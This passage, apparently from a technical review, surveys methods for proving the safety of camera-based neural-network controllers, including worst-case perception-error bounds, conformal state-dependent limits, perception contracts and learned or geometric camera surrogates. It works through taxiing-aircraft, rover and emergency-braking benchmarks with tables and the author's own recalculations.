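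None of these three studies tests a controller that uses camera images. Their test systems all have known equations of motion, and Park and Tu leave control from images to future work. Of the two training methods, Feng and colleagues' looks easier to transfer to vision-based controllers. With a fixed controller there are no command sequences to search, so one simulated run gives the value at its starting state and at every later state in the run. The drone needed 300 starting states and the quadrotor 30,000. At 6 seconds per run, the same numbers of TaxiNet simulations would take 30 minutes and 50 hours.

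Computing the steering commands would take much longer. Park and Tu simulate 512 trajectories of 50 steps in each training iteration, which produces about 25,600 new states. Rendering an image for each state would take about ten minutes at the speed of the 2022 taxiing study, and their training runs for up to 400,000 iterations. The method would therefore have to estimate most commands from stored ones.

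## What if the camera's errors are assumed to be as bad as possible?

Every tube described so far depends on images rendered for thousands or millions of states. A different approach uses no images. It assumes only that the perception error stays within some limit, and looks for starting states from which such errors could cause a failure. Because the error may change at any moment, the analysis treats it as chosen by an imaginary adversary who knows the true state and always picks the most harmful error.

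If the real errors stay within the limit, the adversary could have produced the real run. The resulting tube therefore contains the controller's whole failure region for every time of day and type of cloud in which the limit holds. It may also contain many states from which the real controller never fails, because a real network's errors are not chosen to cause failure.

### The worst error at each moment

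When the error could take two values, the backward update kept the smaller of two results. Lin and colleagues extend this to a continuous range of errors in a framework they call RoVer-CoRe. They write the estimated state as x + e, the true state plus an error. Every estimate has this form for some e, so the only real assumption is the limit on e. The closed loop becomes

x′ = f(x, π(x + e)),

and its Hamiltonian is

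H(x, t) = the smallest ∇V(x, t) · f(x, π(x + e)) over all permitted errors e.

The program now has to find the worst camera error at every grid point, which can be difficult if the controller is complicated. It can also minimise over physical disturbances such as wind.

For the taxiing rule, a formula gives the answer. Only the turning rate depends on the error, so the adversary has to minimise

∂V/∂θ · tan(a(p + e_p) + b(θ + e_θ)).

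Here a = −0.013 and b = −0.44 are the steering gains for angles in radians, and the errors can be at most ē_p and ē_θ in either direction. Over the angles that occur here, the tangent rises with its argument. If ∂V/∂θ is positive, the worst errors therefore make the argument as small as possible. Both gains are negative, so these errors are +ē_p and +ē_θ. If ∂V/∂θ is negative, the worst errors are −ē_p and −ē_θ. In general,

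e_p = −sign(a · ∂V/∂θ) · ē_p,  e_θ = −sign(b · ∂V/∂θ) · ē_θ.

The paper prints "sin" where this formula needs the sign function. Programming the sine would give errors that are too small. For example, V falls by 0.72 m between headings of 12° and 20° in the earlier table of starts 9.5 m off centre, a slope of about −5 m per radian. At that slope, the sine formula would use less than 7% of the permitted position error, and the computed tube could leave out failing states.

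The worst position and heading errors are always at their limits and push the steering in the same direction, so they never cancel, although a real network's errors sometimes do. Down-track position also doesn't matter, because the limits are the same everywhere. The tube looks the same at 110 m, where a painted marking misled the network, as it does at 210 m. Lin and colleagues still used a three-dimensional grid of about a million points, but a two-dimensional one with 10,201 points should give the same result.

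### An aircraft on the centreline

Lin and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on a test set of X-Plane images, then set the limits to cover different shares of those errors and computed a 20-second tube for each share. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, stays on the runway under the worst permitted errors when the limits cover up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but the same start is unsafe at 99.7%.

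We can estimate how wide these limits are. If both errors stay at their limits, the aircraft drifts until the steering command is zero, which happens at

ē_p + 0.59 ē_θ

metres from the centreline, with ē_θ in degrees. A linear approximation of the equations shows that switching the errors' direction during the 20 seconds would do no more harm from this start. The start is therefore safe as long as the sum stays below about 10 m. Limits of 7 m and 5° would just pass. The limits at 99.68% must add up to about 10 m in the same way, so roughly one test image in 300 produced an error beyond limits that are already very wide.

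### What the 99.68% means

The 99.68% is the share of test-set errors within the limits, not the probability that a run is safe. A 20-second run with one image per second uses 20 images. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of exceeding the limits, about 6% of runs would include at least one such error, and at 20 images per second about 72% would.

The proof does not cover those runs, but many of them may be safe, since a single brief error rarely takes an aircraft off the runway. Errors within the limits will also hardly ever follow the worst possible sequence. The actual failure rate could therefore be much lower than 0.32%, but it could be higher if large errors persist from one image to the next.

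The share also depends on where the test images come from. Chakraborty and Bansal found TaxiNet's largest errors near the runway edges, but Lin and colleagues present the errors as histograms, which do not show where they occur. If 4% of the test images come from near an edge and all the errors beyond the limits occur in those images, the limits fail for 8% of the images near an edge, where the aircraft has the least room to recover. The same limits allow errors of many metres on the centreline, where the network may be far more accurate.

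### When the controller is also a neural network

If a neural network replaces the steering rule, no formula gives the worst error. Lin and colleagues then use α,β-CROWN, a program for verifying neural networks, to compute a range U(x) that contains every command the network can issue when the true state is x and the error is within its limits. The adversary picks from this range directly:

H(x, t) ≥ the smallest ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u) over all commands u in U(x).

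The right-hand side can't be higher than the true Hamiltonian, because U(x) includes every command an error can cause and possibly others. A lower Hamiltonian gives lower values as the program steps backward in time, so the computed tube can't be smaller than the true one.

If the controller issues several commands, U(x) is a box and may include combinations that no error produces. If the only command is a turning rate, U(x) is an interval, and the worst choice is at one of its ends. Using the interval then doesn't make the analysis more pessimistic than the possible errors justify, as long as α,β-CROWN finds the ends exactly.

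The test system is a simulated rover, inspired by a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night. It moves at 1 m/s among obstacles and tracks its position by visual odometry, which compares successive camera images. In the dark, the error limits grow by 10 cm per second for each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second for the heading. After five seconds they reach half a metre and 5.7°. Switching on the headlights resets them to zero but uses a lot of energy.

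Lin and colleagues analysed two controllers: a planner whose commands are stored on a grid, and a neural network trained to imitate it. Computing the command ranges took about 30 minutes, and solving for the tube took 20 seconds. The network's tubes were consistently larger than the planner's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation and loose command ranges, but they did not measure either effect separately.

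The adversary is probably too powerful in this example. It can instantly move the estimated position from half a metre left of the true one to half a metre right, whereas odometry errors build up gradually. Limiting how fast the errors can change would make the test more realistic, but the three errors would then become state variables, giving the grid six dimensions instead of three.

### Why random errors miss the worst case

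This planner was also used in the earlier example, where 10,000 random runs per state missed many unsafe states. In those runs, Lin and colleagues drew the errors uniformly from within the limits and recorded the closest approach to an obstacle. Because the planner's commands can be listed one by one, RoVer-CoRe also gives the sequence of errors that causes each failure. The paper shows several runs with these errors ending in collisions, so at least those states are not false alarms.

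The random estimates had stopped changing noticeably after about 1,000 runs, but that didn't mean they were accurate. Suppose a collision requires the error to stay in the worst tenth of its range for ten steps in a row. If the errors at different steps are independent, this happens in one run in 10 billion.

### Comparison with a set-based tool

Many verification tools represent reachable states as geometric shapes instead of values on a grid. Lin and colleagues compared RoVer-CoRe with one of these tools, NNV 2.0, on a rover with a neural-network controller, a single round obstacle and constant error limits of 0.5 m and 0.1 radians. NNV runs the equations of motion backward from the obstacle and wraps the result in a box after every step. The box includes states outside the tube, and the next step starts from all of them, a problem known as the wrapping effect.

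The table gives the volume of each tube in m²·rad. We calculated the last column ourselves, after subtracting the volume of the obstacle (about 19.7) from both tubes.

| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
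| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

RoVer-CoRe's tubes are 1.9 to 3.2 times smaller. Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to errors that compound from step to step. But the ratio does not grow without the obstacle, so much of the increase comes from the obstacle making up a smaller part of each tube at longer horizons. NNV's tubes are much too large from the start. A more precise NNV setting that avoids the boxes still gave twice the volume at one second and was impractical beyond that.

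RoVer-CoRe was also faster, taking about 27 seconds on a graphics card compared with 15 minutes for NNV on 24 processor cores. But the guarantees are not quite the same, because NNV's shapes are designed to enclose the true set, while a grid solver can leave out states near the set's boundary. This error should be small here, since no camera image enters the equations.

### Limits that vary with the state

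One way to avoid a single limit for all states is to measure the errors separately in different regions. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, do this with conformal prediction. They record many runs of the finished system and divide the state space into M regions. For each run, they note the largest error in each region. A region's limit is a high quantile of these largest errors, chosen so that a new run exceeds it with probability at most α/M. The probability that a new run exceeds any of the M limits is then at most

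M · (α/M) = α.

Each score is the largest error during a run's time in the region, so this guarantee covers complete runs, unlike the 99.68%, which counts single errors. A separate program then computes every state the system can reach if its errors stay within the limits.

More regions let the limits follow the errors more closely, but each limit must hold with higher confidence. With 1,500 runs, seven regions and α = 5%, the limit for a region that every run visits is the tenth-largest of its 1,500 scores. Waite and colleagues use a search algorithm to place the region boundaries, giving priority to states that the system visits often or early in a run.

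They tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from greyscale images. They blurred the images, which made the network's errors depend strongly on position. The table shows the widest range of positions that the analysis could not rule out at any one time, on a track 1.8 units long.

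| Error limits, 95% confidence | Widest range | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for all positions | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven regions of position | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one limit, the analysis could narrow the car's position down only to about half the track. Using seven regions makes that range eight times smaller, but the computation takes longer because the analysis has to split any set of states that straddles a boundary and follow each part separately.

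The advantage over time-based limits is smaller in a later comparison. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tuned the time-based method more carefully and added up the widths over all time steps. The total was 4.36 for state-dependent limits with seven regions, 21% less than the 5.51 for the best time-based limits, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. With only two or three regions, the state-dependent limits did worse than the best time-based ones.

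Geng and colleagues also criticise work on vision-based controllers that sets the error limit by hand, which they say makes a formal safety guarantee impossible. They derive their own limits from recorded runs, but the guarantee holds only if new runs use the same controller and follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. If an engineer changes the steering gains, the vehicle visits different states and the runs must be recorded again. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses part of this problem by checking whether a guarantee derived from sampled runs still holds in the environment where the system will operate.

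The 95% is an average over random starts, as in the sampling test for neural tubes. Unlike a backward tube, the method does not show which starts fail.

### Starting from what the controller can tolerate

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) first computes which errors the controller can tolerate and then measures how often the network stays within them. The methods described so far work in the opposite order, measuring the network's errors and then checking whether the controller can tolerate them.

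The calculation uses an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step once it is true. For a lane-keeping car, Hsieh and colleagues require that a combined measure of its distance from the centre and its heading error never increases. They divide the states into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical estimate z from the true values z*. This accounts for systematic bias. An optimisation program then finds the distance from the typical estimate to the nearest estimate that would break the invariant:

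r = the smallest ‖z − (Az* + b)‖ for which the next state violates the invariant.

Any estimate less than r from the typical one is safe, wherever the true state lies in the cell. The set of permitted estimates is called a safe approximate abstraction of the vision system.

In tests with a simulated electric car and a lane-detection network, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the permitted set in several cells of the finest partition. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so with 90% confidence the true share for a cell is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading this share as the probability that the system is safe, because the test images may not reflect how often each situation occurs in practice. The same warning applies to the 99.68% figure.

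The shares were lowest for a car already centred and pointing straight ahead, although this is the safest state. When the combined error is almost zero, nearly any mistake increases it and breaks the invariant. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a weaker invariant, which requires only that the combined error stay below a fixed level. This removed the problem at the centre, but the shares stayed low in two corners of the state space that the researchers describe as truly unsafe.

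### Perception contracts

A fixed radius allows the same error in every direction, but a controller may tolerate a large error in one direction and hardly any in another. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the radius with a perception contract, a logical formula relating the true values to the estimates. Any estimate that satisfies the contract preserves the invariant.

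A decision-tree learner and a solver find the formula in a loop. The learner proposes a formula that accepts all the harmless estimates in the training data. The solver then searches for an estimate that the formula accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the data as a bad example and tries again.

One of the contracts applies to a car 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centreline and pointing slightly toward it. If the position error in metres and the heading error in radians add up to less than 0.163, the contract only requires the heading error to be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6°. Neither error has a lower limit in this case, probably because negative errors make the car steer harder toward the centreline.

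Astorga and colleagues divided the lane-keeping problem into 40 regions. At speeds between 2.5 and 3 m/s, they found contracts for all 30 regions in which every training image had led to an acceptable command. The contracts they found for the other ten regions accept only the harmless estimates.

A contract can also reveal an error that is harmless at the current speed. In one image, the network detected two lanes on a three-lane road. The resulting command preserved the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed, so the estimate violates the contract even when the car is moving slowly.

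In a comparison at constant speed, the contracts included on average at least 99.98% of the acceptable training estimates in the safe regions, compared with 94.7% for the earlier abstractions. In the remaining regions, the contracts included 100% and the abstractions 51%. However, the abstractions took about 5 seconds per region to compute, while the contracts took more than 90. The abstractions were also available for all 40 regions, whereas the contracts covered 33 or 38, depending on the form of the formula.

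The proofs have a small gap because the solver approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns counterexamples that the contract already excludes. If these are the only counterexamples it finds, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract, though they acknowledge that this is technically not a proof.

Later work extends contracts to flight. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) analysed a landing aircraft (6 dimensions) and a drone flying through gates (12 dimensions). They identified conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the vision-based system unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts to correct state estimates during operation.

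### How the assumptions differ

| Approach | Source of the limits | Conclusion | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit for all states | Share of test-set errors | Every start outside the tube is safe | No error exceeds the limit |
| State-dependent limits | Largest errors in recorded runs | A new run stays in the computed sets with 95% probability | New runs resemble the recorded ones |
| Safe abstractions | Controller's tolerance around the typical estimate | The invariant holds at every step | Every estimate is in the permitted set |
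| Perception contracts | Controller's tolerance, fitted to harmless estimates | The invariant holds at every step | Every estimate satisfies the contract |

Abstractions and contracts make failures easier to investigate because an engineer can check each estimate on its own against the true state. But requiring an invariant to hold at every step can rule out errors that the controller would correct a moment later. A tube allows for such corrections because its value function covers the whole run, although it still assumes every later error will be as harmful as possible.

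In all four approaches, the evidence about the network itself comes from samples, so a new image could produce a larger error than any in the data. Ruling this out for every state would require a mathematical model of what the camera sees.

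## Can a model of the camera be included in a proof of safety?

A model of the camera can be a neural network instead of a formula. Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate the image the camera would capture from a given state, then fed those images to the controller. This network is called a camera surrogate because it takes the camera's place in the analysis. Together, the surrogate and the controller network turn a few numbers into a steering command, and existing programs can prove facts about networks of that kind.

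### A network that draws the runway

The surrogate for the taxiing aircraft has four inputs: the cross-track position p, the heading θ, and two latent variables. The latent variables are numbers with no fixed meaning that let the network generate different images for the same p and θ. They compensate for the missing down-track position, which affects, for example, whether the camera sees a dash of the centreline or a gap between dashes.

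Katz and colleagues trained the surrogate as a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network, the generator, produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator improves until the second can no longer do so reliably. The 10,000 training images came from X-Plane and covered a 200 m stretch of runway. Verification programs struggle with standard image generators, so the team trained a smaller network, with four layers of 256 units, to reproduce the generator's images. It outputs the 8 × 16 greyscale images that this version of TaxiNet takes as input. Joining the smaller network to the controller reduces the number of inputs from 128, one per pixel, to four.

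### From one box of states to the next

The state space is a grid of 128 × 128 cells, each 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. For each cell, the program must find the range of commands the joined network can output over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.

The program uses bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network layer by layer. The simplest version keeps one interval per unit, but this loses track of how the units are related. Suppose two units compute x + 1 and x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Their intervals are 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, so subtracting them gives 0 to 2, although the difference is always 1. Better programs keep the formulas x + 1 and x and subtract those, which gives exactly 1. A ReLU unit's graph has a bend, so the program encloses it between two straight lines. For an input a between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and (a + 1)/2. The enclosure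 is tighter for smaller input ranges, so if the final range is too wide, the program splits the inputs and bounds each piece separately.

Now take the cell with positions from 2.06 to 2.23 m and headings from 0° to 0.47°. Suppose bound propagation gives steering angles between −2.6° and −0.8°. For simplicity, we treat one second as a single step. The new position then lies between

p_min + 5 sin θ_min = 2.06 m and p_max + 5 sin θ_max = 2.28 m,

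and the new heading lies between

θ_min + tan φ_min = −2.6° and θ_max + tan φ_max = −0.33°,

after converting the tangents from radians to degrees. This box overlaps 12 cells of the grid, and the next step starts from all 12.

Because the latent variables can take new values at every step, the analysis allows dashes and gaps to appear in any order, including the most harmful one. Like the analysis with bounded perception errors, it considers the worst case, but it includes only errors that the generator's images can cause.

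For these images, Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outward. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10° of straight, it is close to the centreline after 16 seconds and stays there.

### Two ways to lose precision

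*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) traces the excess in these boxes to two causes. First, the calculation treats state and command as unrelated. In the example, the upper limit of the new heading combines the largest heading in the cell with the weakest inward steering, although the controller steers harder when the heading is larger. Even with perfect perception, the calculated range of new headings for this cell is 0.80° wide, while the true range is 0.39° wide.

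The second cause is rounding, a form of the wrapping effect. After each step, the program replaces the computed box with all the grid cells the box touches.

Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by adding the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the program bounds the next state directly. They reduce the second by chaining several copies of the generator, controller and equations into one large network and rounding only at the end, which they call unrolling. α,β-CROWN could not handle the resulting network on the taxiing problem, because its first rough range of steering angles went past 90°, where the tangent is infinite. They instead used nnenum, a program that represents sets as star sets, which record which outputs belong to which inputs.

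| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set near the centreline | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Motion included, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Motion included, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final set is 175% larger than the one from two-step unrolling, but all three methods prove that the aircraft settles near the centreline. The extra precision mattered when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, because only the two-step method could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But the second step multiplied the computing time by 77.

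### The emergency-braking benchmark

The same paper introduced a harder test. A car approaches a stopped vehicle, up to 60 m away, at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times per second. The car fails if the distance reaches zero before the speed does. A 100 × 100 grid divides the distances and speeds into cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A greyscale version of the test uses convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, and a colour version uses attention layers, which compare distant parts of the image.

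Rounding to whole cells makes the one-step analysis fail here. The cell farthest from the obstacle covers distances from 59.4 to 60 m and speeds up to 0.3 m/s. A car starting there slows by about 2.5 m/s every second even without a braking command, so it stops within three time steps and rolls less than 3 cm. But after one step, the range of distances extends slightly into the neighbouring cell, and rounding adds that whole cell, with all speeds up to 0.3 m/s. This repeats at each step, so after about a hundred steps the computed set reaches the obstacle, 60 m away.

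The one-step method therefore proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Random simulations found a crash in 3,463 other cells. The remaining 3,868 cells (38.7%) were undecided, and unrolling further made the network too large to analyse in a practical time.

Cai and colleagues also tried controllers that issue commands less often, so the car moves further in each step and rounding matters less. At 10 commands per second, 7.4% of cells stayed undecided and the number of cells with crashes rose by 1.7%. At 5 per second, 3.5% stayed undecided and the number with crashes rose by 4.4%. The slower controllers are slightly less safe, but more of their behaviour can be proved, so the undecided share is a poor measure of a controller's quality.

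(The paper prints the deceleration as 0.009u + 0.0042 for a braking command u. This seems to be the fraction of 30 m/s that the car loses per time step. In m/s², it is about 5.4u + 2.5, which agrees with the values that Akinwande and colleagues read from the released model. The appendix table of verified cells also seems to swap the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second.)

### What range should the random inputs have?

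A proof covers only the latent values that the analyst allows, and nothing in the physical world determines that range. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with latent values from −1 to 1 but cut the range to ±0.8 because images near the limits had visible flaws. This excludes 36% of the possible pairs of latent values.

The braking benchmark is much more restrictive. The published architecture draws four latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the verification limits each to ±0.01. If the generator was trained on that distribution, all four fall within these limits in about four of every billion draws. The proofs therefore cover almost no variation between images taken at the same distance.

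Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so their surrogate draws exactly one image for each state. They train it to produce images that resemble the real ones and that lead the controller to give the same commands. On the mountain-car task, runs with the surrogate deviated from runs with the original camera by 3.05% of the state range when it was trained only for resemblance, and by 0.07% when it was also trained to match the controller's commands.

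In their 2026 revision, Geng and colleagues compared this surrogate with a GAN on four control tasks. Its reachable tubes were between 2 and 637 times smaller than the GAN's from the same starting boxes. But a surrogate with one image per state can't represent a shadow that is only sometimes there. Giving the highest weight to the controller's response also made the image error 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as giving it no weight, while the commands hardly improved over those at moderate weights. Geng and colleagues note that the surrogate then fits the controller rather than the camera. Such a surrogate might be badly wrong for a retrained controller that relies on other parts of the image.

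### Which way to cut a cell

Even with one image per state, the camera and controller networks caused on average between 67% and 78% of the excess in the tubes, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The networks' share was largest for large cells, because these cover a wide variety of images. Smaller cells help, but halving a cell along each of four state variables produces 16 new cells. Cutting along one variable at a time takes less computation, if the program can identify which one matters.

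Geng and colleagues propose testing each possible cut before making one. For each variable, the program halves the cell, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs. It then cuts along the variable with the largest total. If a cell seems to contain both safe and unsafe states, the program instead cuts across the predicted boundary between them. A statistical model fitted to 1,000 simulated runs predicts this boundary. The prediction affects only the order of the work, so a wrong one can waste time but can't make a proof false.

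The table compares this rule with others on two four-variable problems after 800 seconds of computing. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole.

| Where the program cuts | CartPole, undecided | Braking, undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Along every variable | 21.88% | 80.55% |
| Along the widest side | 17.94% | 76.39% |
| Where the predicted safety margin varies most | 63.36% | 60.96% |
| Where the current command is most sensitive | 86.11% | 83.25% |
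| Where the commands over the whole run differ most | 8.18% | 55.55% |

The cart's speed explains the large differences on CartPole. A single image does not show speed, so the current command does not depend on it, and the fourth rule never cuts along speed. But speed determines where the cart will be in later images, and so affects later commands. The last rule accounts for this by comparing whole runs.

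These are still small problems. The CartPole proof covers 20 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 0.4 seconds. The braking problem differs from the benchmark above in that its starts are only 6 to 8 m from the obstacle and it includes two constants describing the brakes as extra variables. More than half of the braking problem remains undecided.

### Meeting in the middle

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them a physical meaning. In their surrogate for the colour braking benchmark, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°, so a proof over that range covers stated lighting conditions. The proof is somewhat pessimistic because the analysis lets the sun jump to a new altitude 20 times per second. The surrogate has about 29,000 adjustable weights, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN that Cai and colleagues built for the colour version. Akinwande and colleagues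 found that verification with that GAN needed more memory than an H100, a large data-centre graphics card, has.

The procedure starts with 5,000 random simulations in each cell. If none of them ends in a crash, it computes a forward set that bounds the car's future states, first for the whole cell and then for smaller pieces. If this fails, it tries unrolling, and finally a backward analysis. The backward analysis takes the forward set at some intermediate step and over-approximates the states from which the car could hit the obstacle in the time that remains. If the two sets don't overlap, the cell is safe. Neither computation has to cover the full 12 seconds, so each builds up less error.

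| Surrogate and method | Safe cells | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, unrolling | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN, combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour surrogate, combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the safe greyscale cells and 4,216 of the safe colour cells, more than all the other methods together. Unrolling decided only three, and the team does not yet know why it helps so little. The 2,669 cells that had already been proved safe took less than 10 GPU-hours, so nearly all of the 1,043 went on the difficult ones. (The 374 hours in the first row may not be comparable, because Cai and colleagues give that figure for the controller with 10 commands per second.)

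Of the 1,825 undecided colour cells, 1,822 have not been analysed yet. If they follow the pattern of the greyscale cells, the whole colour benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours. The proofs also assume that rounding errors in the bounding software's arithmetic do not invalidate them, which the team does not guarantee.

### What the proof added to the simulations

The completed greyscale benchmark provides a check on the earlier simulations. Random sampling had found a crash in 3,463 cells, and the full analysis found only one more such cell. The analysis was useful mainly because it proved the remaining 6,536 cells safe. No number of simulations could have done this, since they might have missed a rare crash.

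This benchmark is an easy case for sampling because it has only two state variables, the images hardly vary, and 5,000 runs cover a cell densely. Sampling did much worse in the rover test, where the perception error could change at every step.

We also learn little about the vision system from most of the failing cells, because they contain starts from which even full braking comes too late. At full braking the car loses about 7.9 m/s every second, so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. We repeated this calculation for every cell and found such a start in roughly 3,300 of the 3,464 failing cells. The controller is entirely responsible for the failures in only the remaining 5% or so.

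### The cost of attention

The colour result applies only to a modified controller. The original controller for this version estimates distance with an attention network, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a convolutional one. Attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the image, and bounds on such products are loose. To measure the effect, the team gave three networks 10 GPU-hours each on the same surrogate, starting from the same block of cells.

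| Distance network | Weights | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

Among networks of about the same size and accuracy, using attention cuts the number of cells proved safe by more than half. The full-sized attention network is more than twice as accurate as the others but the hardest to verify. An engineer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose a less accurate network, which may be the wrong choice for safety.

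Cai and colleagues verified most of the attention version at 10 commands per second, leaving 7.8% of cells undecided. This took about 3,600 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as many as their convolutional version took.

### Surrogates built from geometry

For simple scenes, an engineer can write the surrogate by hand instead of training it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) do this in *NNLander-VeriF* for a landing aircraft whose camera images show only the two edge lines of a runway. They criticise learned models of perception because engineers can test them only on samples.

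Santa Cruz and Shoukry start from the pinhole camera, in which a point's place in the image depends on its sideways offset divided by its distance. ReLU networks can't divide exactly, so they describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image. This moves the division into the equations of motion. The surrogate network then only has to find which pixels each line passes through, which it does by checking whether the line crosses any of a pixel's four sides. This takes 68 ReLU units per pixel for each line, or 17,408 per line for an image of 16 × 16 pixels. All the weights come from the geometry, so the surrogate needs no training.

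This network can't exactly reproduce the pinhole camera's images, although Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that it does. The camera's pixels jump between 0 and 1, while the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so the network must pass through intermediate values where a line enters a pixel.

Checking a region of the state space took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. The analysis checks only that the aircraft avoids one unsafe region for 20 steps, or 2 seconds. The model does not include image noise, and more pixels would make the analysis slower.

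Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, allow several objects that move in different ways. They cut each object out of an image, together with a mask that records how opaque it is at every pixel. A change of state then moves or rotates each cut-out, and the program layers them back over the background. If a robot arm of brightness 0.2 covers a white background of brightness 1 with opacity α, the pixel has brightness

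0.2α + 1 · (1 − α) = 1 − 0.8α.

If the arm's possible angles give opacities between 0.3 and 0.6, the brightness is between 0.52 and 0.76. The program computes limits like these for every pixel as linear functions of the object's movement, then passes them through the controller and the equations of motion.

The method handles 100 × 100 pixel colour images, far larger than those in the taxiing and braking proofs. Bounding one set of these images took 4 seconds for a single pendulum and 26 seconds for a two-armed one. The bounds are over-approximations, but they loosen with every step, especially for the second arm, whose position depends on the first. Estornell and colleagues warn that learned surrogates may not give true over-approximations, because a trained model generates the images.

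Their own guarantee holds only if the scene consists of flat shapes that slide and turn. The scenes in their simple simulations do, but a runway photographed from a moving wing also changes in perspective, light and shadow. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) mentions another approach, which analyses a camera-guided vehicle in a given three-dimensional scene by grouping inputs that lead to the same command, but this requires a complete model of the scene.

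### The proof covers the surrogate, not the camera

All these proofs cover only the images that a surrogate can produce, and a real camera may capture something else. The learned surrogates are trained on images from a simulator, and they may differ from that simulator, which itself differs from the real world.

Katz and colleagues measured the first gap by searching all permitted latent values for the generated image closest to each training image. This exposed a faulty generator that drew the spaces between centreline dashes but never the dashes. A proof based on that generator would have ignored part of every real run. The measurement is therefore useful for rejecting bad surrogates and comparing the rest.

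Pixel error is less useful for showing that a surrogate is good enough, because small differences between images can change the commands. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Akinwande and colleagues found a typical pixel error of 0.041 for the taxiing generator used in the original proof and 0.032 for their own best surrogate. In the stress test described earlier, pixel changes of at most 0.028 were enough to drive the aircraft off the runway. A surrogate's errors are not chosen to do harm, as those changes were, and some of the measured error is variation that other latent values would reproduce. Even so, a pixel error of this size does not rule out differences that would affect safety.

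A complete proof is little evidence of a surrogate's fidelity, as the greyscale braking result shows. Akinwande and colleagues also scored how well each surrogate preserves the structure of a scene, where 1 is a perfect match. The GAN used in the fully decided benchmark scored 0.45, the lowest of the surrogates they tested, and their colour surrogate scored 0.82. The comparison may be unfair to the GAN, because the test images came from the same set of simulations as the colour surrogate's training images, and the GAN's training data are not public.

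Comparing commands is more relevant to safety than comparing pixels. Katz and colleagues simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions with both real and generated images and got similar paths, but these simulations also test only a sample. Suppose a painted marking causes the network to give wrong commands along 2 m of the 200 m training stretch. Only about 100 of the 10,000 training images would come from there, spread over all positions and headings. The generator could leave the marking out and still score well on average, so the proof would miss the failure.

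A statistical margin can cover part of the gap. In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues measured how far runs with the surrogate strayed from runs with the original camera, used conformal prediction to bound this distance for new runs, and enlarged the reachable sets by the bound. Their laboratory, Safe Autonomous Systems @ University of Florida, announced in *New preprint* that this had transferred the guarantees to the real image-based system. That system was a simulation, and the 2026 revision leaves this transfer to future work.

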